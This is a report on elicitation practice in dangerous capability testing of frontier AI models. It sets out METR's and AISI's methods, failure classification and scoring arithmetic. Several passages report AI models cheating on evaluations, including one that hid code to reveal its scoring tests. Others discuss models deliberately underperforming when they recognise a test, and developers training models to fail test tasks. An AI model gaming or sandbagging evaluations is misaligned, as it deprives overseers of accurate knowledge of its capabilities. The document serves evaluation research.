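# Elicitation guidelines for dangerous capability testing of frontier AI models

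## What elicitation is and why a capability test needs rules for it

Elicitation is the work an evaluator does on an AI model after training to get the best performance out of it. The evaluator may reword the instructions, connect the model to software tools, let it work for longer, or train it a little further on similar problems. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute.

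Elicitation effort matters most in dangerous capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack, helping with a biological weapon, or conducting AI research on its own. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, tie their safeguards to the results through capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards.

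METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, gave an early worked example of how a decision can depend on a test score. Its draft protocol of March 2024 converts test results into a time horizon, which is roughly the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The developer adjusts that number for improvements it expects later, then compares it with thresholds for keeping the model's weights, using the model internally, releasing it, or building a larger one. METR suggested, as a very conservative starting point, that a horizon below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe from any of these steps unlikely. If an agent scored fifty minutes because its browsing tool kept crashing, but would have scored two hours with a working tool, the developer would take the lower score as permission to go ahead.

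The fault in that case is under-elicitation, which means testing a model so weakly that it scores well below what it could do. A reader therefore cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or the tester did not try hard enough to bring it out.

### One agent, one task

The choices that separate a weak test from a strong one are easiest to see in a single example. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes one set of cyber tests in unusual detail. AISI gave nine models 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent must find a string of text (the flag) hidden in a computer system. Each model tried each task ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Each transcript is the full record of what an agent read, wrote and did in one attempt.

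Before testing, the evaluator has to choose a version of the model. The version that a developer sells usually declines dangerous requests, but some developers also supply a refusal-free version for testing, often called "helpful-only". AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes access to such a version as essential for bringing out a model's full capabilities. One of the nine models, which AISI labels B4, illustrates why. In about 30 per cent of its attempts, B4 did almost nothing except apologise and decline, typically by typing its refusal into the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether B4 could solve the tasks it had never tried.

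The agent then receives a prompt made up of two messages, one explaining its role and situation and the other stating the task. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, warns in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that small differences in a prompt can produce large differences in a score. AISI's agent worked inside a sandbox, an isolated Linux machine, with five tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and a tool for submitting a flag. An evaluator who left out the two programs for taking compiled software apart would still get a score on every task, including those that require analyzing such software.

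A scaffold connects the model to those tools. It is software that turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop and managing its memory. In AISI's version, the model writes a comment and requests a tool, the scaffold runs the request, and the output goes back to the model along with the earlier messages. If the model writes something without requesting a tool, the scaffold inserts a message telling it to continue. AISI found two problems that a pass rate does not show. Three of the nine models requested a tool in fewer than 75 per cent of their messages and used up part of their budget on these reminders, though AISI thought that rewording the prompts might help. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high".

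The loop continues until the agent submits the correct flag, exceeds the amount of text the model can hold at once, or reaches its token budget, the cap on how much text it may read and write in one attempt. AISI set that budget at 2.5 million tokens, and most of its transcripts ran to between 100 and 800 messages. The capture-the-flag example in the *Tutorial* for Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, stops the agent at 30 messages, which is sensible for a demonstration but would have cut off most of the runs in AISI's study. Much higher caps can also limit a score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes a score as only a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out.

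A pass on a capability test can be misleading, just as a failure can. A pass is a spurious success if it does not show the ability under test, either because the model cheated or because the scorer was faulty. This can happen even when scoring seems as simple as running a short piece of code to check whether the submitted text contains the flag. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

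### One success in how many attempts?

The evaluator must also decide how to combine repeated attempts. Single-attempt success is the average share of attempts that succeed. AISI's headline figure is instead pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k separate attempts. The newest model from each developer solved 55 per cent of AISI's tasks at least once in ten attempts.

An agent's success rate on a single attempt can be far lower than its chance of succeeding at least once in several. If it has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Both figures are correct, but the ten-attempt figure better describes an attacker who can retry easily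 and tell when an attack has worked, while the single-attempt figure better describes one who will set off an alarm at the first mistake.

Software defaults can determine this choice without anyone noticing. *3CB*, a benchmark of offensive cyber skills, counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. But according to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a user who changes the number of attempts without changing the related setting gets the average instead. The word "attempts" is also ambiguous. In the Inspect tutorial it means extra chances to submit an answer within one run, while in AISI's study it means starting the whole task afresh.

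A fixed token budget also forces a choice between more attempts and longer ones. Fifty million tokens allow one long attempt, with room for the model to notice and repair mistakes, or twenty attempts at AISI's earlier cap. If a tester reports only the total, the reader can't tell which the model got.

### Why failure proves less than success

An agent that finds the flag by legitimate means has shown that it can. If it fails, the conclusion depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the agent had it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) formalizes this asymmetry for harmful outputs, and the same arithmetic applies to abilities.

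Let q₁ be the probability that a test produces a success if the model has the ability, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the model lacks it. After n independent failures, the odds that the model has the ability change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

A factor close to 1 means that the tester has learned almost nothing from the failures. Suppose an incapable model never passes the test, so q₀ is zero. If the set-up is so poor that even a capable model would pass only 5 per cent of the time, ten failures in a row reduce the odds that the model is capable to about 60 per cent of their starting value. If a capable model would pass half the time, the same ten failures reduce the odds to about a thousandth of their starting value. Elicitation makes a low score more informative by raising q₁, the chance that a capable model passes.

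A reproduced success, by contrast, multiplies the odds by 1/ε in Kaur's analysis, where ε is the procedure's false-positive probability. If ε is 5 per cent, that is a factor of twenty. But success is not always stronger evidence than failure. Finding nothing is good evidence when the test would very probably have found what it was testing for. In one of Kaur's examples, where the riskier model would produce harm on 1 per cent of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single harmful output.

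This result is hard to use in practice for two reasons. First, failures may not be independent. If the scaffold cuts off the task instructions, it does so on every run, so a thousand failures are no more informative than one. Second, nobody knows q₁ for a model whose abilities are still in question. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Filan asked METR's co-founder what evaluators could and could not test for. Barnes said, in part, "We don't have good evidence of upper bounds." She added, as some reassurance, that METR had tested GPT-4 before its release and the public later discovered fewer unexpected abilities than METR had forecast.

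Further training on examples, perhaps the strongest of the usual techniques, does not remove the doubt either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do better with some inhuman strategy than by imitating the human demonstrations in its training data. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Barnes thought this implausible for the public models of 2024 and increasingly plausible for later ones. At the time, she worried more about clumsy evaluators, the problem that guidance on elicitation mainly addresses.

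### Why "good faith" needs content

A developer wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark and will work hard to get one. In a dangerous capability test, it has an incentive to get a low score, because a result above the threshold can mean expensive security, limits on use or a delayed release. Elicitation also takes engineering time, and that unwelcome result may be all it visibly produces. METR was especially concerned about developers revising their tests after a model has crossed a threshold, warning that they "might face intense pressures" to design the new tests to give the desired answer.

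A developer could go further and adjust a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. METR's guidelines for capability elicitation (2024) give this as one reason to insist on active elicitation, which makes such gaming harder. The incentive to get a low score can also distort results without any dishonesty, because engineers are less likely to look for a bug when a score is as low as everyone hoped than when it is suspiciously high.

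Outside testers do not share the developer's motive, but they have less time and often less access. AISI divides its testing into tiers and says the quickest, which takes a few days, gives low confidence that testers have reached the most advanced capabilities.

In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to make a "good-faith best effort" to fix certain failures. The phrase is vague on its own, because a team that tried two prompts and a team that worked for a month could both sincerely claim to have met it. Guidance makes it more specific by setting rules for four things that another person can check.

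Elicitation rules can specify how long evaluators should iterate on an agent and on which tasks. In each iteration, evaluators run the agent, find out why it failed, change something and run it again. They normally improve the agent on a development set and take the reported score from a separate test set, because an agent tuned on the tasks used to measure it will look more capable than it is.

A capability test also needs rules for environment bugs, which are faults in the task, scorer, sandbox or infrastructure rather than the model. Somebody has to decide whether to count a run that hits a bug as a failure, rerun it or drop it from the results.

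Evaluators also need to classify failures of the agent itself. A spurious failure has an easy general fix and is not evidence about the model's ability. B4's refusals are a clear example, and a crash caused by an environment bug also belongs here. A genuine failure, which METR calls "real", has no obvious fix and may reflect a limit of the model. A trade-off failure falls between the two because it is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others. AISI's transcripts contain plenty of behaviour that is hard to classify. One model kept switching between approaches and another started repeating itself, which might be a fault in the scaffold or the best that model could do.

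The last is documentation, which covers what the evaluator records and who can read it. The transcripts, the token budget and the reasons for discounting a run all help readers judge how far to trust a score. Much of this is missing from the system card, the report a developer publishes at release about a model's tests and safeguards.

### The main documents

METR and AISI have produced much of the published guidance on elicitation and much of the evidence behind it. AISI's contributions include *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study with the security company Irregular, and an international joint exercise on testing agents. Developers make their own commitments in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these frameworks partly on whether the developer's elicitation matches the effort a real attacker would make.

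| Date | Publisher or author | Document |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | METR | Guidelines for capability elicitation |
| March 2024 | METR | Example evaluation protocol |
| October 2024 | AISI | Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems |
| July 2025 | AISI | A structured protocol for elicitation experiments |
| July 2025 | AISI and partners | International joint testing exercise: Agentic testing |
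| October 2025 | AISI | Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts |
| March 2026 | AISI and Irregular | Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks |
| July 2026 | AISI | More compute, more capability |
| July 2026 | Kaur | What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove |

Few people in the field dispute that evaluators should make a serious effort to elicit a model's capabilities, but views differ on four more practical questions. When may a tester stop iterating and report the score? Can evaluators classify failures reliably enough that two of them reading the same transcript would agree on which ones count against the model? Do the organisations that publish or endorse guidance follow it when they test their own models? How much money, skilled labour and time with the model before release does a serious effort require?

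## METR's answer: limited effort, with every failure sorted and explained

In its March 2024 guidelines, METR tries to get a realistic score without requiring unlimited work. The score should reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. The evaluator needs to make only the basic improvements before the test, then studies the remaining failures and corrects the score for any that someone else could easily fix.

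Suppose a criminal steals a model that fails half its tasks because it refuses to attempt them. The thief could remove the refusals with a little training. A score that counts those refusals as failures is accurate for the model as tested, but it is a poor measure of what the thief could do with it. METR is cautious about models that stay on the developer's own servers for a similar reason: if many people use a model, some of them will try prompts and tools that the evaluators never thought of.

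### From a basic agent to a reported score

METR asks the evaluator to start with basic elicitation, which means giving the model at least some training in following instructions, using tools and working towards a goal, then putting it in the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and manage tasks too long to fit in its context at once. METR supplied some baseline agents but expected developers to have significantly better ones, for example with stronger browsing tools or more computation spent on choosing each action. An evaluator who has several versions of the model or scaffold should use the one that performs best.

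A new model should also be at least as good as its predecessors at basic skills, such as using the right format to call a tool. If it is worse, the most likely explanation is a poor set-up.

The evaluator then iterates on the development set, looking for the most important causes of failure. The evaluator can fix each cause by training the model further or changing the scaffold, or patch over it by manually correcting the fault when it occurs. In her interview with Filan, Barnes described a patch from METR's early work on GPT-4. The model was bad at browsing the web, and METR expected better tools to arrive soon but had no time to build them. So a person acted as the browser, describing pages and clicking buttons when the model asked.

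Barnes's reason for doing this is that if every task fails at the browser, the evaluator learns nothing about the later steps. Once someone has patched the browser, the evaluator learns either that the agent can finish the task or where it fails next. The same reasoning explains much of the rest of the method.

By the same logic, METR lets evaluators stop only once they have fixed or patched over every spurious failure on the development set. They must also have either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the top five causes and found new types emerging once those were fixed. If an agent keeps failing in new ways after five fixes, one more fix probably won't make it succeed. An unsuccessful attempt to fix a genuine failure still counts as addressing it.

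METR does not explain how it chose the number five or define a "type" of failure. An evaluator who counts all browsing problems as one type has four more to address, while one who counts pop-ups, logins and slow pages separately has only two more.

When the loop ends, the evaluator runs the agent on the test set and identifies every failure. METR permits three treatments of a spurious failure at this stage:

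- fix the cause and rerun the task
- patch over the fault and let the agent continue from that point
- count the run as a success

Genuine failures normally count against the model. The evaluator can either correct trade-off failures on the test set as though they were spurious, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set and let any that remain count against the model. METR's detailed steps, though not its summary, also allow the evaluator to patch over a particular genuine failure if they decided to do so during development and apply the patch to both the development and test sets.

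This procedure works only if the development and test tasks differ enough. Barnes told Filan that a prompt useful on a wide range of tasks is fair because anyone could use it all the time, but a hint written for one task needs more care. Ideally, she said, the development set should differ from the test set as much as the test set differs from the real world. If the test tasks are much narrower than the real danger, the evaluator may have to deliberately make the two sets less alike.

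### Three kinds of failure

METR counts a failure as spurious only if a small change would fix it and the same change would work on practically every other task. Its examples include refusals, agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, and an agent that submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of its token budget left.

Failures caused by bugs always count as spurious, and some bugs are easy to overlook because they never affected the human testers who tried the task first. For example, a website may block the agent for behaving like a bot, or the testers may have relied on information the agent can't get.

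Faults in the model's own behaviour require more judgement. METR treats a habit as spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and it recurs mostly in the same direction. For example, always assuming that tasks are easier than they are is a consistent bias that a little training could remove, whereas sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how many tokens an approach will use is a genuine weakness.

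A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if one piece of text added to every prompt would supply what the model lacked, such as today's date or an explanation of its tools. It is genuine if the model needed a hint about the specific task.

When a failure is what METR calls "real", the evaluator cannot tell whether more elicitation would help. METR's examples include a model that reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept and one that struggles to use information from earlier in its context. The class also covers failures caused by an inadequate scaffold when a better one would take a lot of labour to build. "Real" failures are therefore not always limits of the model, and a patient attacker could get past some of them.

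One of METR's examples of a trade-off failure is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would fix that run but might cause failures in others where the checking was needed. Another example is a browsing tool that misreads a particular website and needs special code to handle it. METR treats this as a trade-off, even though it looks like a bug, because code written for one page would fit the agent too closely to one task.

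The differences between categories can be subtle. METR lists giving up on a task with most of the budget unspent as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on one approach to a task as a trade-off. When METR published the guidelines, it had not tested whether evaluators can draw such distinctions consistently.

### How much the score can move

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 40 times on the test set, and the agent passes 12 times. The evaluator classifies 8 of the 28 failures as spurious, 6 as trade-offs and 14 as genuine. The agent's score depends on how the evaluator then treats these failures.

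| Treatment of the failures | Successes out of 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Let every failure stand | 12 | 30% |
| Rerun the spurious failures, half of which then pass | 16 | 40% |
| Count the spurious failures as successes | 20 | 50% |
| Count the trade-off failures as successes too | 26 | 65% |

METR's rules exclude only the score of 30 per cent, because the evaluator has to deal with the spurious failures. They allow the other three, provided the evaluator chose a policy on trade-offs during development. Two evaluators could therefore agree on the cause of every failure, follow the guidelines, and report 40 per cent and 65 per cent for the same agent. If a developer had set its capability threshold at 45 per cent, one evaluator would report that the model was below it and the other that it was above.

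One permitted treatment is to rerun the task, which shows what the agent does once the fault is gone. In this example, half of the reruns still fail, so the original fault was hiding another one. Another permitted treatment is to count a spurious failure as a success. This assumes that the agent would have finished the task, which will often be too generous, but it is quick. If a model stays below the threshold even at 65 per cent, the developer does not need to rerun anything.

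With 40 independent runs, chance alone could move a score by about 15 percentage points in either direction. A larger test set would reduce that error but not the 25-point gap between the lowest and highest permitted scores, which comes from the rules. Classification adds to the uncertainty. If a second evaluator reclassified four genuine failures as spurious and counted them as successes, the score would rise by another ten points.

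METR does not allow researchers to lower the total score through their choices about which runs to exclude or repeat, and it treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. But an evaluator who wants a low score can still choose the lowest permitted figure. METR asks for a written description of each failure, and a careful reader could work out the whole range of permitted scores from these descriptions, but not from the headline score alone.

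### Checks on the evaluator

METR's other safeguards are meant to catch mistakes and bad faith. The evaluator checks the results for what METR calls red flags, patterns that suggest something has gone wrong. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on repeated attempts at one task, for example, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may sometimes crash. If a score is unusually high compared with those on tasks thought to be similarly hard, someone may have misjudged the task's difficulty.

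Other red flags concern the results as a whole. An agent's success rate should be close to 100 per cent on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and occasional passes on very hard ones suggest lucky guesses. In its companion protocol, METR describes an agent that passes 70 per cent of tasks that take a person several minutes and 20 per cent of those that take more than 64 hours. METR's formula gives this agent a time horizon of 2.8 hours, but METR says to assume the figure is misleading.

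A much higher score on the development set than on the test set is also a warning sign, because the evaluator may have overfitted the agent to the development tasks. METR suggests testing a less closely fitted agent to see whether the tuning lowered the test score. It also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4. Another possible check it mentions is to use password-locked models, which show their full abilities only when given a password.

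A third party can then review the work by reading the transcripts of the test runs. Every run that counts as a failure should have a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer confirms that the failure is genuine or a trade-off, and looks for an acceptable reason why it remains. METR accepts four reasons:

- the failure did not appear on the development set
- the evaluators tried to fix a genuine failure there and could not
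- they fixed a trade-off there, but the fix did not carry over to the test set
- the failure remained after they had dealt with the five biggest causes

This check has some gaps. All four reasons depend on what happened on the development set, but METR describes the reviewer reading test-set transcripts. To confirm that the evaluators tried to fix a failure, the reviewer would also need records of the earlier iterations. A narrow development set also makes the evaluators' job easier, because a genuine failure that never appeared there can pass the check even if nobody tried to fix it. Read literally, METR's wording requires a failure either to belong to the right class or to have an acceptable reason, although the rest of the procedure suggests that METR meant both.

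The evaluators finish with a report that explains any red flags and why the agent fell short on each imperfect run. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added for later improvements is large enough. METR limits the first declaration to known approaches that would predictably produce a large gain. The evaluators do not have to rule out that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that works very well within a week.

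METR's reports on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview show what evaluators can do when they lack that confidence. METR reported that neither model outperformed the best public model it had already evaluated, but that it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

METR says that ideally someone would check the declarations afterwards. A second team would try to improve the model's performance significantly, and evaluators would later compare what agents could do with what the first team had projected. This is the only safeguard in the guidelines that tests the declarations directly, but METR does not require it, and the results might come only after the developer had released the model.

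### Why successes are harder to discount

METR applies a stricter rule to spurious successes. The evaluator may alter a task and rerun it only if a clear bug makes the task differ from its specification, or if people who repeat the task now find it significantly easier than the original human testers did.

The difference exists because the developer has an incentive to get a low score. A developer trying to stay below a threshold gains nothing by calling too many failures spurious, since that raises the score, but it can lower the score by calling successes spurious. In the 40-run example, dismissing four of the twelve passes as flukes would reduce the uncorrected score from 30 per cent to 20 per cent.

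METR also requires specific evidence before an evaluator excludes a task because they suspect the model remembers the solution. It is not enough that the model did much better on that task than on others; the evaluator needs evidence such as long passages copied from a published solution, or a high score from an agent that shows little understanding of what it is doing.

### The case for the method, and its weak points

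The best argument for METR's approach is that evaluators can't try everything, so they need a practical rule for choosing which failures to work on. METR directs their effort to the failures that someone else is most likely to remove. The rules also push many evaluator mistakes in the safer direction. An evaluator who wrongly calls a failure spurious makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards but will not lead to a dangerous release.

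Barnes gave Filan an example in which METR's judgement held up. Early versions of GPT-4 often wrote as though they could see text that was not there. METR guessed that further training would easily remove this habit, so the testers corrected it whenever it appeared. By 2024, Barnes said, models had mostly stopped doing it. She also said that even with such faults corrected, GPT-4 could not do the dangerous tasks because it failed in other ways. This is one case, reported by someone who helped develop the method, but it shows how the method can support the conclusion that a model would still fail with its easily fixed faults removed, which a low score alone could not.

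The approach also helps detect whether a developer has made too little effort at elicitation, which secret test questions do not do. METR points out that developers usually train their models to be helpful assistants, which leaves the models poorly prepared for long autonomous tasks. A developer that wanted a low score could therefore make little effort at elicitation, without needing to see the tasks in advance. Somebody has to check that effort, and a transcript with an explanation for every failure gives them something to examine.

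METR admits that if a developer trained a model specifically to fail the test tasks, general elicitation would not undo that training. This weakens the claim in METR's guidelines that active elicitation makes such gaming harder.

The method also depends on weaknesses showing up as specific failures. Some technique might improve a model's reasoning on every task, and nothing in the transcripts would point to it. METR acknowledges this, and says that a month of unsuccessful work by a developer's team is only "moderately good evidence" that others could not make large gains without a large effort. The team may have missed a simple trick, or general progress in building agents may later make the same improvement easy. Even if evaluators do everything METR asks, their conclusion covers what another team could achieve quickly and predictably, not what a state or a well-funded criminal group might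 achieve by working for much longer.

In summarising the guidelines' strengths and weaknesses, METR said the score could be too high if evaluators wrongly treated failures as spurious, and too low if they made the opposite mistake. It also said the work took a lot of labour. The most serious limitation is that the method was untested. METR said it had not used it in a full evaluation, or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure were natural groups or responded to fixes as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

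### What METR has done since

METR does not appear to have revised the guidelines. It released them in a collection labelled v0.1, which it called a "beta" and hoped to improve through numbered versions. In August 2026 the guidelines still included the warning about informed guesses. They also still lacked the score that a reference model should get, which METR had promised to add after completing a full trial.

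METR's practice has since changed. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (November 2025), METR still distinguished between genuine and spurious failures. Its staff read many of the failed runs and found that some tasks were broken, because they assumed the agent had tools it lacked or gave ambiguous instructions. Under the 2024 guidelines, METR would have corrected those runs before reporting a score. Instead, it left them in the main result, a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. As a separate check, it repeated the calculation without seven faulty tasks and got 3 hours 28 minutes.

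METR called this check "a highly biased procedure", because it had looked for faults only in runs that failed. The 2024 method has much the same bias, which serves there as a safety margin. By 2025, though, METR was using its scores to compare models over time, and an upward correction is less useful for that. Removing the same seven tasks also raised the earlier GPT-5's time horizon by about 28 per cent, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR instead got its safety margin from a forecast, which projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. It argued that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the dangers it was considering.

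METR treated suspicious successes differently. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff read those runs and judged that 14 were real cheating. METR marked all 14 as failures, which reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. In its main result, METR therefore corrected spurious successes but not spurious failures, the reverse of the priorities in the 2024 guidelines. METR had good reason to be less worried about gaming here because it was an outside evaluator and considered the cheating unambiguous. It also reported that the opposite choices, counting the cheating as success and removing the seven faulty tasks, gave an estimate of about 5 hours 15 minutes.

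METR also relied on an assurance from OpenAI that was close to the first of its 2024 declarations. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this and said its assessment assumed it was true.

In January 2026, METR moved many of its corrections from individual runs to the tasks themselves. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes removing 15 tasks and updating 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, the scoring had errors, or the estimate of how long a person would need had changed. Fixing a task applies to every model and can lower scores as well as raise them, so the evaluator has fewer decisions to make after seeing the results.

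METR has also moved away from the advice to use the best available scaffold, at least as a general rule. *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's standard scaffolds, which are not specifically optimised for any family of models, with Claude Code and Codex, coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. The products did not do better. Codex had also performed significantly worse in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, where METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour, although it could not run exactly the same tasks. A developer's own scaffold is therefore not always the strongest, but the choice can still matter. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on METR's previous testing software than on its replacement.

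By June 2026, how METR treated successes mattered far more than how it treated failures. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In some intermediate submissions, the model hid code designed to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised it above 270 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

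Counting cheating as success raised the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold, compared with less than 40 per cent seven months earlier. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and based its conclusions about the model's risks partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. METR's usual rule produces the lowest of the three estimates. A developer that applied this rule to its own tests would have a reason to look for cheating wherever a success was inconvenient, which is the kind of gaming that METR's 2024 rule on spurious successes was meant to prevent.

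## The UK AI Security Institute's answer: run elicitation as a controlled experiment

By mid-2025 AISI was researching elicitation for cyberattacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, and its researchers found it hard to apply lessons from one area to another. AISI described elicitation as "part science, part craft" and said the methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how the institute's researchers ran elicitation experiments, and AISI published the resulting protocol in July 2025.

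Under the protocol, an evaluator who wants to improve an agent measures how often it succeeds, changes something, and measures again. METR instead has the evaluator judge each failure. Suppose an agent loses track of its instructions halfway through a long task. An evaluator following METR decides whether that failure has an easy general fix and, if it does, corrects the score. An evaluator following AISI gives the agent a file for notes, reruns the tasks, and keeps the file if the success rate rises. AISI's method can detect a general gain in reasoning that no single failure would have suggested. It can also miss a fix that helps with only one or two tasks, because such a small gain looks like chance.

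### What the checklist asks for

AISI's post briefly lists the checklist items under the headings of scientific rigour, knowledge sharing and craftsmanship, and links to the full version. To see what the items involve, suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a cyber agent does better when its prompt tells it to write a plan before acting.

The evaluator first needs a baseline, which is the same agent without the planning instruction. Everything else should stay the same, including the token budget. AISI later found that larger budgets raise scores on cyber tasks, so a planning agent with more tokens than the baseline could score higher even if planning added nothing. The baseline should also be a reasonable agent, because a planning instruction may help a model with a one-line prompt but do nothing for one that already reasons step by step.

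AISI also asks the evaluator to specify the type of analysis. In this example, the evaluator might ask whether planning raises the average success rate, or whether it lets the agent solve any task it could never solve before. Answering the second question requires many more attempts per task. An evaluator who chooses the question after seeing the data can pick whichever answer looks better.

The next step is a pilot study, a small trial before the main experiment. It might show that the agent writes an excellent plan and then stops, treating the plan as the whole assignment. Testing three tasks first can expose this problem before researchers run three hundred.

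The evaluator must also prevent data leakage, in which information from the test tasks gets into the agent's design. If someone reads a failed test run, notices that the agent never looked for hidden files, and adds "check for hidden files" to the prompt, they have leaked part of the answer. AISI also warns about distribution shift, meaning differences between the tasks used to improve the agent and those used to score it. For example, a planning prompt that works well for attacking websites may work poorly for reverse-engineering compiled software.

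Researchers then report the result in a shared format whether or not planning helped. AISI says this saves colleagues from repeating failed experiments. It also helps readers judge whether an apparent success is due to chance. If an evaluator tests twenty useless instructions, each at the usual 5 per cent significance level, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to work, assuming the tests are independent. Readers who are told only about that one can't take the failed attempts into account.

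In the remaining checklist items, AISI tells researchers to find and fix egregious failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompt techniques that could improve performance, such as asking the model to reason in writing. Egregious failures presumably overlap with what METR calls spurious ones, though AISI does not define "egregious" in its post. It also does not explain when a researcher has exhausted prompting. A team can work through a list of known techniques, but each can be worded in endless ways. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as evolving norms and has a working group to develop them.

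These craft items are the only part of the protocol that directly requires effort. An evaluator could satisfy all the other items with two weak prompts and a flawless experimental design. AISI's post also gives no figures on whether the checklist raised scores or made results more consistent between researchers.

### How the approach became international guidance

AISI's approach reached a wider audience in July 2026, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests of language models. The guide refers readers to AISI's protocol for the details of elicitation. It is written for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models built by others. The Network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and the UK is coordinating it in 2026.

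It also draws on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The draft contains voluntary practices for setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST uses the term "performance optimisation" for what AISI calls elicitation. Researchers at Princeton University commented that accuracy alone was not a sufficient objective and asked NIST to give more attention to reliability.

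NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October 2026, and the Network's July guide cites the draft. The NIST centre responsible for the draft is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The Network's most specific advice on elicitation is to divide the tasks into three separate sets. The first has two to five tasks, which the evaluator explores by hand, reading closely what the model does. The second, the tuning set, is typically 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and is for trying out prompts and settings. The evaluator keeps the last 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score and does not look at them until tuning is over. In the terms used so far, the first two sets make up the development set and the third is the test set. The Network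 calls tuning on the same tasks that produce the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

The evaluator records each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. An entry might read, "Told the model to give dates as numbers, because the scorer rejected three correct answers; passes rose from 13 to 15 of 42." The evaluator also records the settings they tried and dropped. Readers can then see whether the evaluator made a serious attempt or stopped after the first few ideas.

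The Network also advises evaluators to begin with small runs on part of the data rather than a full run, to catch bugs and check that the software is saving its logs. They should then alternate between small debugging runs and larger ones until they trust the set-up. It also advises labelling every log as belonging to a debugging, development or final run. Without the labels, somebody could later mistake a debugging run for a result, or deliberately present it as one.

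The Network wants evaluators to look for faults in how the model is hosted as well as in their own software. Companies that host the same model can deliver materially different performance, for example because one has compressed the model to save money or allows it less context. The Network suggests running the exploratory tasks and comparing the score with the developer's published figure. This would expose a badly broken model, but five tasks are too few to distinguish a model that should pass 80 per cent of the time from a degraded copy that passes 60 per cent.

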